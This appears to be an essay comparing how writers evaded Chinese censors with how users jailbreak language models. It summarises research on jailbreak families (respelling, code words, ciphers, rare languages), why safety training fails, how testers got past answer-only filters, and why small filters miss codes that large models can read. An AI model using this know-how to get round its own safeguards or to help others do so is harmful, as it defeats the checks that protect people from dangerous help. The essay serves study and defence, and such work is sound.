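# What the history of evading censors predicts about language model jailbreaks

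## How censors and AI safeguards decide what a text means

Censorship is the suppression of speech or writing by a government or another institution with power over it. Some states make writers submit a text for approval before publication. In England, a parliamentary order of 1643 and later an act of 1662 required printers to get a licence before printing; the act lapsed in 1695. Other states let a text appear and then remove it or prosecute its author. In either case, the censor is the person, office or, nowadays, program that decides whether the text may reach its readers. Writers have responded with evasion devices, which are changes to a text, such as a sound-alike word, an allegory or a code, that get its meaning past the censor to its intended readers.

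Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have a problem that looks similar to the censor's. They try to stop their models from helping with certain things, such as weapons and computer break-ins, and some users reword their requests until the model helps. An input that succeeds in this is called a jailbreak. Jailbreaks that change the request in the same way form a family. Several families, such as putting harmful requests into code, fiction or verse, resemble techniques that censored writers used long ago. If the resemblance is deep enough, developers might learn from the long history of censors and writers which jailbreaks will last and which countermeasures are worth using. The comparison covers only reading and evasion, and implies no moral equivalence between a dissident and someone seeking help with a weapon, or between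 a state censor and a company's safety staff.

### The writer, the censor and the reader

*Creative Language Encoding under Censorship* (Ji and Knight, 2018), a position paper on coded language in online posts, describes the writer's situation using three characters from cryptography. Alice wants to tell Bob something, and Willie reads every message on its way. Ordinary encryption would solve this if Alice and Bob had agreed on a key beforehand, but people posting on social media usually have no chance to do that. Alice therefore has to put clues to her meaning in the message itself, and Bob must be able to follow them without special knowledge.

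Clues that help the intended reader tend to help the censor too. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this trade-off on 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They disguised each sentence in seven ways and at five strengths, which gave 700 items, then asked seven language models to recover the original words and judge whether the sentence was misinformation. With an average of 2.7 code words per sentence, GPT-4o-mini still flagged half of the sentences, but a single code word was enough to cut its correct recovery to 40%. When words were misspelled instead, the model could still read most of them, and it flagged more than 80% of the sentences even at the highest strength.

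Language models stood in for human readers in that test, and a reader who shared some history with the writer would surely have understood the code words better. Without that advantage, when reader and censor had the same knowledge, the reader stopped understanding the code words before the censor did. A writer needs the two to differ in what they know, look for or are willing to act on.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) built such a difference into a game named after Aesopian language, the scholarly term for veiled writing, above all in Russian and Soviet literature. One model plays an author who must write about a banned topic, such as democracy. The author's goal is for an "inquisitor" to read the story as praise of the monarch and for a "critic" to see what it is really about. The critic keeps everything the author has written, while the inquisitor keeps only its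 own past verdicts and a profile that marks the author as loyal or disloyal to the state. The author dies after writing three stories that both readers see through.

The best author, GPT-5, averaged 2.2 successes in up to ten stories. When the profile called the author disloyal, GPT-5 had none. The inquisitor and the critic were copies of one model, so the gap between their readings came from what each had been told and had retained. A large part of it came from the inquisitor's opinion of the author. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well write better allegories. The finding about reputation should stay relevant for longer, because human censors also consider who wrote a text.

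### Safety training and filters

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and then learns to follow instructions. In safety training, which comes next, developers collect judgments from people or another model about which answers are better, and use them to make the model itself more likely to refuse a harmful request or limit its help.

Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that does both. A filter called Jev scores each request for harmfulness. If the score is above an upper threshold, Jev blocks the request. If the score is in a middle range, the model writes an answer and Jev checks that too. Requests with lower scores go to the model without a second check,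 though the model may still refuse them.

Censors and filters also produce false positives, meaning they block harmless texts. In one configuration, Jev stopped 24 harmless requests from a test set of questions that merely sound dangerous, while the model itself refused only three more. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that an undefended model refused 8% of 100 harmless requests. Putting a guard model in front of it raised the figure to 26%, and a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39%.

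The newest systems check input and output together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers at Anthropic got around a filter that checked only the answer by having the model reply in substitute terms that looked innocent without the question. Anthropic responded with a filter that checks the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in about 695,000 on the old one. That is about half the rate, although two vulnerabilities are not many to base a rate on. A later version, which also uses probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it works), flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation of these filters.

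Protection against jailbreaks varies a great deal between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. One that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000. A claim about what AI safeguards can stop should therefore name the model, just as a claim about censorship should name the country and decade.

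### An early account of why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were the state of the art, and later studies still rely on that explanation.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023) attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm, and a user can write a request that makes these goals conflict. In one test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of 32 requests when asked plainly, and to 25% when the prompt also ruled out the usual ways of phrasing a refusal. Reversing those added instructions reduced the figure to zero, so the increase came from the content of the instructions and not just from the extra text.

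The other cause, mismatched generalization, arises because safety training uses much less material than general training and covers far fewer kinds of text. A model can therefore read some kinds of text in which it has never learned to refuse. The clearest example was a common computer encoding that turns a sentence into a string no person can read at sight. Encoded requests had an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer) of 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was less vulnerable. It mostly failed to understand the requests, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to count either way.

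Single tricks of this sort worked some of the time. When the researchers tried 28 attacks on each of 32 requests, at least one attack worked on every request with both leading models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. On a further 317 requests they tried only the three strongest attacks, and at least one worked on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a message cannot flag its content. Theorists later developed this point into proofs about the limits of filters.

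The percentages are out of date, but the explanation has held up better. It remains a hypothesis because the researchers could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models and had to base it on how the models behaved. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returned to mismatched generalization by combining techniques that models can withstand individually.

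Wei and colleagues do not discuss state censorship, so any parallel with it is an inference. A fairly close parallel to mismatched generalization would be an official whose instructions cover pamphlets and who is then handed a fable. Competing objectives fit less well, because although a censor may also want publishers to stay in business, a writer cannot strengthen that wish through the wording of a manuscript.

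### Where jailbreakers and censored writers part ways

A censored writer usually sends information he already has, and he succeeds once a reader understands it. Jailbreaking gives the censor two chances to intervene, because the jailbreaker is asking for information he lacks. He must get a request through and then get back an answer that is correct and detailed enough to use.

It also makes a message lose more of its usefulness when disguised. Cunningham and colleagues used a set of hard science questions to test two jailbreaks that break up a request and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without the disguise, 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. A reader who catches half the hints in a political allegory still gets the message, but a technical procedure with half the steps wrong is useless. The person following it cannot easily tell which steps are wrong,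 because they lack the knowledge needed to spot the errors. Opinions are therefore likely to survive an evasion device better than instructions.

Censors and AI safeguards also differ in the punishment that evaders face. Ji and Knight note that users of Chinese social media must register under their real identities and that platforms remove accounts. Under such conditions a writer needs deniability, so the text must have an innocent second reading that would hold up in front of an official. A jailbreaker usually has less to fear, often no more than a closed account, and so can send something that looks like nonsense or is plainly suspicious, and try again when it fails. The author in the *Aesopian* game had ten stories and three strikes, while Anthropic's testers had 695,000 attempts. The historical record therefore consists mostly of techniques that people could risk being caught using,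 and it offers little guidance on attacks that work once in fifty thousand tries.

A state censor and a text's intended reader are different people, but in a jailbreak the model is both. It is the intended reader because it has to understand the request, and safety training also makes it a censor. If it has worked out the hidden meaning, the information that would justify a refusal is already somewhere inside it, and Anthropic's probes make use of this.

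The drawback is that the model reading a request and the filter checking it can share blind spots. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same aim, from blunt to indirect. The model Gemma 4 answered 12 of them when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Of these, the best of four separate text filters let 153 through, and the worst let 321 through. The model and the filters had all learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Training can repair some of this. After Karne fine-tuned one filter on reworded requests, both harmful and harmless, it caught 89% of the requests the model would answer, up from 24%.

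### Sorting the devices

Ji and Knight classify coded language by its purpose, which ranges from dodging censors and hiding drug deals to joking, and by what the writer encodes. The second classification is more useful here because the same device can serve all of these purposes. In entity encoding, a new name replaces a person or thing. Chinese users called the politician Zhou Yongkang "Master Kang", a brand of instant noodles, because the two names share a character. Story encoding disguises a whole passage. After the politician Bo Xilai was arrested, one post described a tug-of-war in Beijing with nine contestants, who stood for the nine members of the Communist Party's Standing Committee. Ciphers, finally, transform a text by rule.

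Those categories cover changes of word, story and code. Sarcasm and acrostics get only a passing mention, and splitting a claim across several texts gets none. The historical cases therefore need three more categories, for changes of stated attitude (as in sarcasm), form (as in acrostics) and distribution (as in split claims).

| Device | What the writer changes | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
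| Word | A name or term | The sound, nickname or reputation behind it |
| Code | The whole text, by a rule | The rule |
| Story | The people, place and events | The real events that run parallel |
| Stated attitude | The opinion the text appears to hold | A sense of what the author really thinks |
| Form | The genre, metre or arrangement on the page | A habit of looking at more than the sentences |
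| Distribution | The places where the parts of a claim stand | The patience to put them together |

The boundaries are loose, and writers combine devices freely. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer scheme for the top of the table, dividing coded expressions into 11 classes according to how a reader recovers the meaning. Including the list in the instructions to GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy at spotting coded posts from 78.5% to 84.3%, so a good catalogue of devices is also a modest aid to censors. The scheme classifies expressions within a single post, so it leaves out anything a writer spreads over several.

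Jailbreak researchers independently arrived at a similar order. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorts jailbreaks by level of language, from spelling and script through words, sentence structure and meaning to pragmatics, which includes role-play and persuasion. This scale does not match the table row by row, and most pairings of a historical device with a jailbreak family are inferences, since the two literatures seldom cite each other.

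### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to a noodle brand and to an encoded request: what the writer changed, who could decode it, what content it could carry, how the censor responded, and what drawbacks that response had.

To decode "Master Kang", a reader had to work out only a single name. Anyone who knew the noodles and followed politics could do it, which included a great many people and presumably the censors. The nickname identifies only whom a post is about. It could not convey a set of instructions, and the writer still has to express the dangerous part of the post in some other way.

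Censors responded to code words partly with a blacklist that they kept updating. The blacklist also blocked unrelated posts, most visibly when a listed word was an ordinary one. In July 2012 a rainstorm in Beijing killed 77 people, partly because the government was slow to respond. According to Ji and Knight, censors then added the word "accident" to the list, which removed posts about accidents of every kind along with criticism of the government.

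## Homophones on Chinese social media

*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes the basic filtering method, which is also the oldest. Software compares each text with a blacklist of forbidden character strings and flags any match. If the writer changes one character in the string, the match fails. Chinese users substitute look-alikes, abbreviations and numbers, but their best-known device is the homophone, a different word that sounds the same or nearly the same.

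Mandarin has many characters but few syllables. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) reports 12,166 characters but only 419 sounds in 11.7 million posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. The count treats syllables that differ only in tone, or pitch movement, as one sound. Each sound has about 29 characters on average, so a two-character word has hundreds of possible spellings that sound the same or differ only in tone. Native speakers can often tell from context which word the writer meant.

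The classic example is "river crab" (*héxiè*), which users substituted for "harmonize" (*héxié*) after that word became slang for censorship. The two words differ only in the tone of the second syllable. A post about crabs looks harmless, so the writer also has some deniability.

A homophone can lead to other code words that are not homophones. During protests over frozen bank deposits in the province of Henan in July 2022, some users wrote *Helan*, the Chinese name for Holland, instead of Henan. Others then called the provincial capital "Amsterdam" and the deposits "tulips", according to *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and 'Misspelled' Words* (What's on Weibo, 2022). Readers who had worked out "Holland" could follow these terms, but software that looked only for sound-alikes would have missed both because neither sounds like what it stands for.

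### The 2015 Weibo experiment

Censors can add a popular pun to the blacklist as soon as they notice it, so Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues wrote a program that chose substitutes at random. For each character in a forbidden word, the program looked up other characters with the same sound. It ranked the possible combinations by how common their characters were and picked one of the top 20. The result was often meaningless, as when the word for "government", *zhèngfǔ*, became two ordinary characters, read *zhèng fū*, that do not form a word. The program favoured common characters partly to help readers and partly because those characters also appear in innocent posts, so a censor searching for them would get many false positives.

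To test the program, the researchers collected 608 posts that Weibo had censored between 2009 and 2014 and replaced the words that had probably triggered the censorship. They submitted both versions of each post from 12 new accounts and checked every minute for 48 hours which posts other users could see.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 | 576 |
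| Weibo removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared for other reasons, mainly closed accounts | 195 | 62 |
| Total gone after 48 hours | 226 | 239 |
| Average life of posts that Weibo removed individually | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Altered posts lasted three times as long as the originals, but that comparison covers only the posts that Weibo removed individually, and just 31 of those were originals. Most of the other lost originals disappeared because Weibo had blocked or frozen six of the 12 accounts by the end of the study. Closing an account takes down all its posts, whether or not a censor has read them. These closures also weaken the study's other main finding, that both versions ended up censored at about the same rate (41% of the posts that had appeared), because closing a few accounts could easily have hidden a real difference.

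Another odd result is that 91% of the originals appeared on the site, even though Weibo had censored all of them before. The paper suggests two reasons: the censors may have been lenient with the researchers' accounts, which had no followers, and many of the posts discussed events that were long over. Posts on more recent subjects did fare worse. Established accounts and recent news would have made a harder test, but the researchers avoided existing accounts because using them might have endangered their owners.

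The altered posts were only somewhat more likely to appear (95% against 91%), and those that Weibo later censored had stayed up longer. This is roughly what one would expect if the keyword software missed them and human censors found them afterwards. Weibo's censors often delete a post within the hour, so even a short delay gives other users time to forward it.

To test whether people could understand the altered posts, the researchers hired 22 native speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had three of them read each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty. Only about 30% of readings recovered every original keyword, though, and about 60% recovered at least half. A reader can often follow a post without knowing exactly which word was replaced. Still, the figure of 605 relies on readers' own reports, and the instructions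 had told them to expect homophones. Two of the three posts that confused most readers were about news from 2013 and had their key terms replaced.

### What homophones cost the censor

The most original part of the study is its estimate of how much work a censor would have to do to catch the substitutes. On average, each forbidden keyword led to 5,510 false positives in the sample of 11.7 million posts. Weibo users wrote about 100 million posts a day, so the full site would have roughly 47,000 false positives per keyword per day.

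The censor could block every matching post, but for the 422 keywords in the study, that would remove nearly 20 million posts, about 20% of everything written on Weibo that day. Alternatively, people could sort the matches by hand. At 50 posts a minute, sorting 47,000 posts would take more than 15 hours every day for a single keyword.

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues considered this a heavy workload. They did not extend the estimate to all 422 keywords, but doing so gives about 6,600 hours a day, or some 830 people on eight-hour shifts. Chinese companies have hired more censors than that. The estimate could be too low, because it averages over a keyword's possible substitutes and a censor who had to watch all 20 would get more matches. It could also be too high, because a post that matches several keywords needs only one reading. And the censor has to do this work only if enough users adopt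 the substitutes to make them worth looking for.

### Nicknames that spread

When users choose their own substitutes, they do not choose at random. Chen, Zhang and Wilson (*Tweeting Under Pressure*, 2013) followed about 280,000 politically active Weibo users for 44 days in the spring of 2013. They looked for "morphs", their term for alternative names, including homophones, look-alikes, metaphors and vague descriptions. Users had coined new morphs for 11 of 37 trending topics.

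Morphs were rare in topics that the censors mostly left alone, apart from a few jokes. In the two most heavily censored topics, they far outnumbered the original words. One of these topics was a story about President Xi Jinping and a Beijing taxi driver. Users referred to the driver either by name or as "Beijing taxi driver", and at first both were equally popular. About ten hours after posts with the original words began to disappear, use of the vague phrase rose sharply and the name became less common. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern only once and say that something else may have caused it.

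Few individual users changed their habits, and only about 9% used both the original word and the morph. The vocabulary shifted because people who joined the conversation later used the morph from the start. They also used it in comments, where the researchers saw no political censorship. In heavily censored topics, 44% of the comments under posts that used the original word had the morph instead. By then, people were probably using the morph as the ordinary term and not only as a precaution.

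Readers have to learn a shared nickname only once, but censors can learn it too. Earlier research that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite found that nicknames invented by people were more fitting and amusing than computer-made ones, and also easier for a program to decode. Random substitutes avoid the blacklist, but every reader has to work out the meaning again each time.

### How the censors replied

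Some censors responded by making their lists much longer. Beyondsoft, a company that screens content for Chinese media firms, advertised a database of 100,000 basic sensitive words and more than three million derived from them, according to The New York Times' *Learning China's Forbidden History, So They Can Censor It* (2019). That is about 30 variants for each basic word, compared with the 20 that the Weibo program chose from.

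Beyondsoft's software coloured the suspicious words on a page. A page full of colour went to a person for a closer look, while one with only a word or two coloured could usually pass. This differs from both options in the 2015 calculation, which were to block every match or to read every match. It makes a very long word list practical, but a text whose meaning depends on one well-chosen code word has a good chance of getting through.

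Human censors also had to know what an allusion referred to before they could recognise it. Beyondsoft employed over 4,000 content reviewers, up from about 200 in 2016. Most were graduates in their twenties, and many knew nothing about the crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Senior staff therefore spent a week teaching recruits the history that the state censors, and the recruits had to pass a test after two weeks. At the start of each shift they answered about ten more questions, and the results affected their pay. They had to know, for instance, which Han dynasty emperor stood for which Communist leader, a code that users had borrowed from a commentary on a Hong Kong news site. To keep the database current, the company used anti-censorship software to read websites that the government blocks.

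More recently, platforms and officials have moved against wordplay in general. On 13 July 2022, Weibo announced that it would clean up homophones and other "misspelled" words that spread harmful information, refine its keyword software and encourage users to write standard characters. The state-run Global Times (2022) reported that the video site Bilibili took similar action. By 2014, the censors of Chinese social media were already blocking 64 terms related to Tiananmen, including sound-alikes for "six four", the date of the crackdown.

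The national internet regulator and the Ministry of Education followed in October 2024 with a campaign against irregular language on homepages and trending lists. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) reports that the official aim was a healthy online environment for children. The campaign covered distortions of the sound, form and meaning of words. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* (2024) lists homophones among its targets.

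Nobody appears to have measured wordplay before and after these campaigns, so their effect is largely unknown. The immediate reaction was more wordplay and more deletions. In 2022, some Weibo users promised to go on misspelling, and one blamed their misspellings on a poor education. In 2024, many people commenting on a newspaper's post about the campaign said they used homophones only because so many ordinary words were off limits. Within three days, many of those comments had disappeared, according to China Digital Times (2024), a site that archives censored Chinese posts.

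People also routinely alter spellings in posts that aren't political. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese film-summary videos posted before 2025. Zhao collected them from YouTube, but most of the channels also publish on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters at least once, most often in words to do with killing and death. Zhao then restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial checkers that creators use to look for risky terms. Neither checker flagged 110 of 171 altered words. The checkers are not Douyin's own filter and may miss some banned terms, but a Douyin vice-president has also dismissed some of the supposed bans as rumours.

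Creators therefore seem to be disguising many words that censors aren't looking for, so a strange spelling is weak evidence of a forbidden meaning. An ordinary spelling can be just as hard to judge. Michigan Public (2024) describes a blogger whose question about how to clean a flask was taken down because the word sounds like Xi Jinping. "Narrow-necked bottle" is also a known code word for Xi, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words* (2022). The blogger may have been asking an innocent question about glassware or referring to Xi, and the text alone doesn't show which.

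### Respelled words in requests to AI models

Some jailbreaks use the same device. The user misspells the words most likely to trigger a refusal, or replaces them with innocent ones, and leaves the rest of the request in plain language. Jailbreaks that encode the entire request are a separate family. The Weibo studies predate today's chatbots, so the comparison is an inference.

The comparison with homophones fits input filters best. A filter that looks for particular words can miss their homophones, as Weibo's keyword software does, and its developer can likewise respond by adding variants. The model behind the filter is also the intended reader, so a homophone is useful only if the model recovers its meaning but does not respond as it would to the plain word.

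Tests of how well models read disguised Chinese help show how wide that gap is. They measure whether a model can recognise abuse when asked to judge a post, not whether it can be tricked into giving harmful help, so they are better evidence about filters than about refusals.

In 2025, models often missed disguised abuse. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts containing sound-alike spellings from the platform RedNote. Half were offensive, and the other half were playful or mistyped. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall, caught 54% of the offensive posts. Substituting one Chinese character for another was harder to detect than using letters or numbers, presumably because the result can look like an ordinary sentence. One post literally said that a building was sheltered from the wind, but by sound it said that an idiot had gone crazy. When the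 researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it explained why the sentence about the building was harmless, and its overall detection rate fell from 44% to 37%.

Software can catch homophones that nobody has thought to list by converting a text into pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and looking for matches there. This also produces false positives, because different words can share a spelling without tone marks. For example, "to beat someone" and "grown-up" both become *da ren*. Guo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving GPT-4o the pinyin together with the original characters. It then caught 50% of the offensive posts, up from 44%, and wrongly flagged 9 of the 250 harmless ones, up from 6.

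Training a model on disguised examples can make it flag harmless text. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only ten such examples. For two kinds of disguise, detection rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of normal Chinese texts that the model called toxic also rose, from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still could not interpret the disguised words. It had apparently become more likely to flag Chinese posts in general, which is not much better than blocking every post that contains the word "accident". A larger training set with plenty of harmless odd spellings might well have avoided the problem.

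Newer models do better, though not all of them. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on posts disguised by appearance instead of sound. The disguises either split characters into their component parts or replaced those parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. People who saw the altered characters one at a time, without context, identified 99% of them. The disguises raised the share of harmful posts that the models judged harmless by 6.1 percentage points. They also raised false positives by 4.7 points, so the models did not simply become more lenient.

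The models differ widely from these averages. The table gives the share of each model's correct judgments that stayed correct when the researchers disguised both the offensive words and the text around them.

| Model | Characters split into parts | Symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
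| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |

These percentages exclude the many posts that a model had already misjudged in plain form. Even the best model agreed with the human labels only 71% of the time before any disguise, partly because it had to choose among four categories. Warning the models that a text might contain disguised characters helped a little. Across all 12 models, it raised the share of correct judgments that stayed correct with foreign symbols from about 76% to 78%, and GPT-5.5 benefited more than most.

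Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that respelling largely stops working as models improve. The leading companies have released stronger models since, and simple misspelling is probably a poor way to jailbreak them. FAR.AI's failure to find a reusable jailbreak for two of the leading models also suggests this. A weaker model, or a small filter in front of a strong one, may still be vulnerable. There is little direct evidence either way, because the recent Chinese tests did not measure attack success rates.

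Replacing words with innocent ones is likely to keep working longer than misspelling them, because nothing in the text looks odd. In the COVID-19 test by Fillies and colleagues, code words hid far more from the models than spelling mistakes did. But when a jailbreak uses a substitute that no community already uses, the word's meaning usually has to come from the conversation itself, so a filter that reads the whole conversation can look for it there. Anthropic's filter that checks answers together with requests relies on the same idea.

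A developer could also copy Weibo's 2022 policy and treat irregular writing as suspicious in itself. Wang and colleagues advise against this because dialect, mixed scripts, playful typography and ordinary mistakes also look irregular. A social media censor can only leave a post up or take it down, but a chatbot has the gentler option of asking the user to repeat the request in plain words. That should take someone with a harmless question only a few seconds.

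## A banned interview re-encoded by its readers in 2020

On 10 March 2020, the Chinese magazine *People* published an interview with Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. In late December 2019, Ai had received a test report on a patient with unexplained pneumonia. She circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent a photograph of the report to another doctor, and the picture soon spread among doctors in the city. Police reprimanded eight people who had passed it on, including Li Wenliang, who later died of COVID-19. Ai's hospital accused her of spreading rumours. In the interview, which Hong Kong Free Press (2020) translated in part, she said she regretted not speaking up more.

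The interview came out on the day President Xi Jinping made his first visit to Wuhan since the outbreak. Censors quickly removed it from the messaging app WeChat. The magazine issue soon disappeared from newsstands too, according to *Whistleblowing doctor missing after criticizing Beijing's coronavirus censorship* (2020), an alert from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Readers then began to repost the interview in forms that WeChat's software would not recognise. They re-encoded the whole text rather than disguising a word or two, as people had done when they wrote "Holland" for Henan.

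### The versions and who could read them

Nobody has a complete list of the versions. Taipei Times (2020) reported translations into at least five languages and at least 22 changes of format. In a chapter of Imbach's *Digital China* (2024), Elvin Meng points to an archive of more than forty versions. Sun and Wright put the number above 100 in *Relay activism and the flows of contentious publicness on WeChat* (2023). Censors deleted many versions before anyone could save them, so even the highest count may be too low.

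| Version | What a reader needed |
|---|---|
| Pinyin | Ordinary schooling and some patience |
| "Martian" script, a teenage fashion of the 2000s that uses odd-looking characters | A little practice |
| Korean | Korean, or a translation program |
| QR codes, one per paragraph | A phone camera |
| Four-digit telegraph codes | A code table |
| Oracle bone script, about 3,000 years old | Specialist training |
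| Elvish, from *The Lord of the Rings* | A very unusual hobby |

Several of the people who made these versions explained how to decode them. The telegraph post began by explaining that Chinese telegraph offices had given each character a four-digit number. Meng describes a version in DNA code that came with a key, and another that told readers how to find an online converter. A human censor could follow the same instructions, but the codes had to defeat only software, so they did not need to be secret.

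Meng also examines an English version intended for Chinese readers, much of it apparently machine-translated. It calls Ai "Affin" and a former classmate "a college student", and leaves out why Ai called herself the person who "handed out the whistles". Readers can still tell that she received the report, passed it on and got into trouble for it.

A version in ancient Chinese writing was far harder to read but drew more than 40,000 views in an hour before censors removed it, according to Coda Story. Few of those viewers can have read all of it.

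There is little other evidence of how long the versions lasted. Chinascope reports that copies of the original were gone within three hours. In Brookings' *Skirting Chinese censorship with emoticons and telegraph codes*, the China researcher David Bandurski writes that such posts often disappeared within seconds, minutes or hours. Nobody seems to have compared how long each version lasted, as Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues did with homophones, so there is no way to tell which encoding worked best.

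Sun and Wright measured attention to the affair by searching WeChat's public accounts for Ai's name or her nickname, "whistle-giver". They found 15,806 articles from between 10 and 20 March. In a sample of about 1,600, 81% were clearly about the affair. Of the articles that shared or recreated her story, 867 had more than 10,000 views each. Sun and Wright searched for ordinary Chinese characters, so they would have missed any post that was in code from the title onwards. The results also show that WeChat was not removing every post that mentioned her.

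### Exact words, but little deniability

A code can preserve a text character by character, which is a great advantage for a news report because it depends on names, dates and quotations. Readers could have learned from an allegory that a hospital had punished a doctor for giving a warning, but they could hardly have learned that Ai agreed to the interview at about five in the morning on 1 March, or that a colleague of hers died of COVID-19 at 5:32.

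The drawback is that a coded text looks strange. Unlike the post about a tug-of-war in Beijing, a page of four-digit numbers has no innocent reading. Sun and Wright suggest that people who posted one may have felt protected by the number of others doing the same. It presumably also helped that the interview had first appeared in a magazine belonging to the People's Daily group, the Communist Party's publisher.

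WeChat's software checked messages on the company's servers for forbidden combinations of keywords. By 2018 it could also read the text in images, according to research that Meng cites. Chinese platforms also keep digital fingerprints of banned files to block exact copies.

A few weeks before the interview appeared, a WeChat post described how users had responded to such measures. They first uploaded screenshots instead of text, then rotated them by 90 or 180 degrees so that readers could turn their phones to read them. When the software began checking all four orientations, users drew semi-transparent lines across the words. The lines also made the text harder for people to read, and human censors still deleted the images eventually.

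One person can invent a new format in an evening. The platform then has to build a way to recognise it, but can keep using what it builds. ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, a newsletter that translated the interview, raised the concern that censors would use the many versions to train their algorithms.

### Informing readers or protesting

A person known online as Turtledove, who made the version in ancient writing, told Coda Story that telling more people the facts would help contain the outbreak. In the same article, the Hong Kong media scholar King-wa Fu called the reposting a protest. He said people wanted to show their anger at the censorship, even if the censors won in the end. ChinaTalk also considered the versions mainly protest art, because some were barely readable.

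The choice of formats suggests that Fu is right about much of it, since nobody would have chosen Elvish only to reach Chinese readers. Variety did help to inform people, though, because software that recognised the Korean version would not recognise the telegraph version. Sun and Wright add that some participants may have wanted to keep the censors busy, and that the game was fun.

Still, people who saw an unreadable version learned that censors were deleting an article and could look for a readable copy. One was available on GitHub, a foreign code-sharing site that China had left largely unblocked. Protest and the spread of information therefore reinforced each other, and the strangest versions probably helped most by drawing attention to the plainer ones.

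Posting peaked between 11 and 13 March, and from 15 March the authorities eased their censorship of the article. Sun and Wright call this a temporary victory. They do not separate the effect of the coded versions from that of the general anger, and Xi's visit was over by then. Public attention soon moved to the hospital's Communist Party secretary, whom the government dismissed in August. China Digital Times' *Translation* (2021) reports that people used the tactic again a year later, in another round of collective disobedience over the censorship of a case in which a young policewoman had been sentenced to more than ten years in prison.

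### Ciphers and rare languages in jailbreaks

Two kinds of jailbreak resemble the re-encoded interview. In one, the user writes a request in a cipher or an unusual script. In the other, the user translates it into a language that is rare in the model's training data. The comparison is an inference, though some of the methods are the same. Morse code and emoji are among the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers, and most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked working safeguards.

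Like the WeChat posts, these jailbreaks rely on a code that the reader already knows or can learn from the message. A large model can read many codes and languages because its training text contains examples of them. The filter in front of it is usually a smaller model, since the company has to run it on every message, and a smaller model can read fewer of them. The filter may be unable to decode a message even when the message includes the key.

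Zhu and colleagues tested this ability in three Claude models using encoded science questions. Opus 4.5, the strongest, could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5, the weakest, could not. Decoding success correlated closely with correct answers (r = 0.79). A filter with Haiku's decoding ability would presumably fail on the same four ciphers, though Haiku is not Anthropic's filter.

The gap may widen as models improve. Each new model can probably decode some messages that its predecessor could not, and if the developer keeps the filter small to save money, the main model will be able to decode more messages that the filter cannot. The developer can respond by improving the filter or by using probes, which benefit from the main model's ability to decode.

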